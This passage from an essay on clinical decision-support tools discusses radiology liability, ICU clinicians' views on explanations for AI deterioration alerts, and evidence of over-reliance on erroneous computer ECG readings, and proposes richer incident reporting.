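Legal liability gives hospitals another reason to pay for a separate first reading. In a 2026 mock-jury study, 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who had read a scan once, and 53% still faulted one who had read it twice. This suggests that a radiologist who skips the second reading to get through a long worklist takes on a legal risk as well as a clinical one, while the hospital benefits from the time saved. The study doesn't show that a second reading catches more errors, because it measured only mock jurors' opinions.

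The explanations clinicians say they want reflect the same shortage of time. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the main factors behind each prediction. Half of the participants asked for simple, concise and optional explanations. One doctor said the tools people use are those that "require the least amount of effort", and another worried that a slow tool would distract from the patient.

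Participants thought explanations would be most useful to junior staff and in complicated cases. Half said explanations could also help during cognitive overload and prompt safety checks. In these situations, clinicians have the least knowledge or attention to spare for reading an explanation, so they may skip an optional one when it would be most valuable. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations become less important as clinicians grow familiar with a tool and learn to trust its predictions. Relying less on explanations is efficient if the tool stays accurate, but experienced users may not look at them when the tool fails.

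The researchers also showed participants two explanations of the same alert, produced by different methods. For one patient, one method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the other omitted it. Most participants weren't troubled by such discrepancies as long as the alert was right. They would assess the patient either way. This is sensible for an alarm, where the patient's condition is the best check on the advice. It also suggests that clinicians would use the explanation to decide what to examine, and seldom to test whether the software is right. However, the participants were giving opinions about a prototype and had not used AI-based decision support at work. Every alert they saw was correct, so the interviews can't show how they would respond to a wrong one.

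Evidence from real patients shows that over-reliance does harm but provides little information about the conditions that lead to it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. A doctor can check such a reading against the tracing, so opacity seems an unlikely cause. But the figures don't show whether the doctors were rushed or knew which tracings the software tends to misread.

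The New York records of prescribing alerts have a similar gap, since they contain nothing on interruptions or time pressure. To help answer this question, an incident report would need to include more than the fact that a clinician followed wrong advice. It would also need to describe what the screen showed, what the clinician had learned about the tool, how long they had and what else they were doing. Hospitals could reconstruct much of this from software logs, training records and staff rotas. They would need the same details for cases in which a clinician caught the error, so that they could check whether doctors who missed errors were busier than those who caught similar ones.
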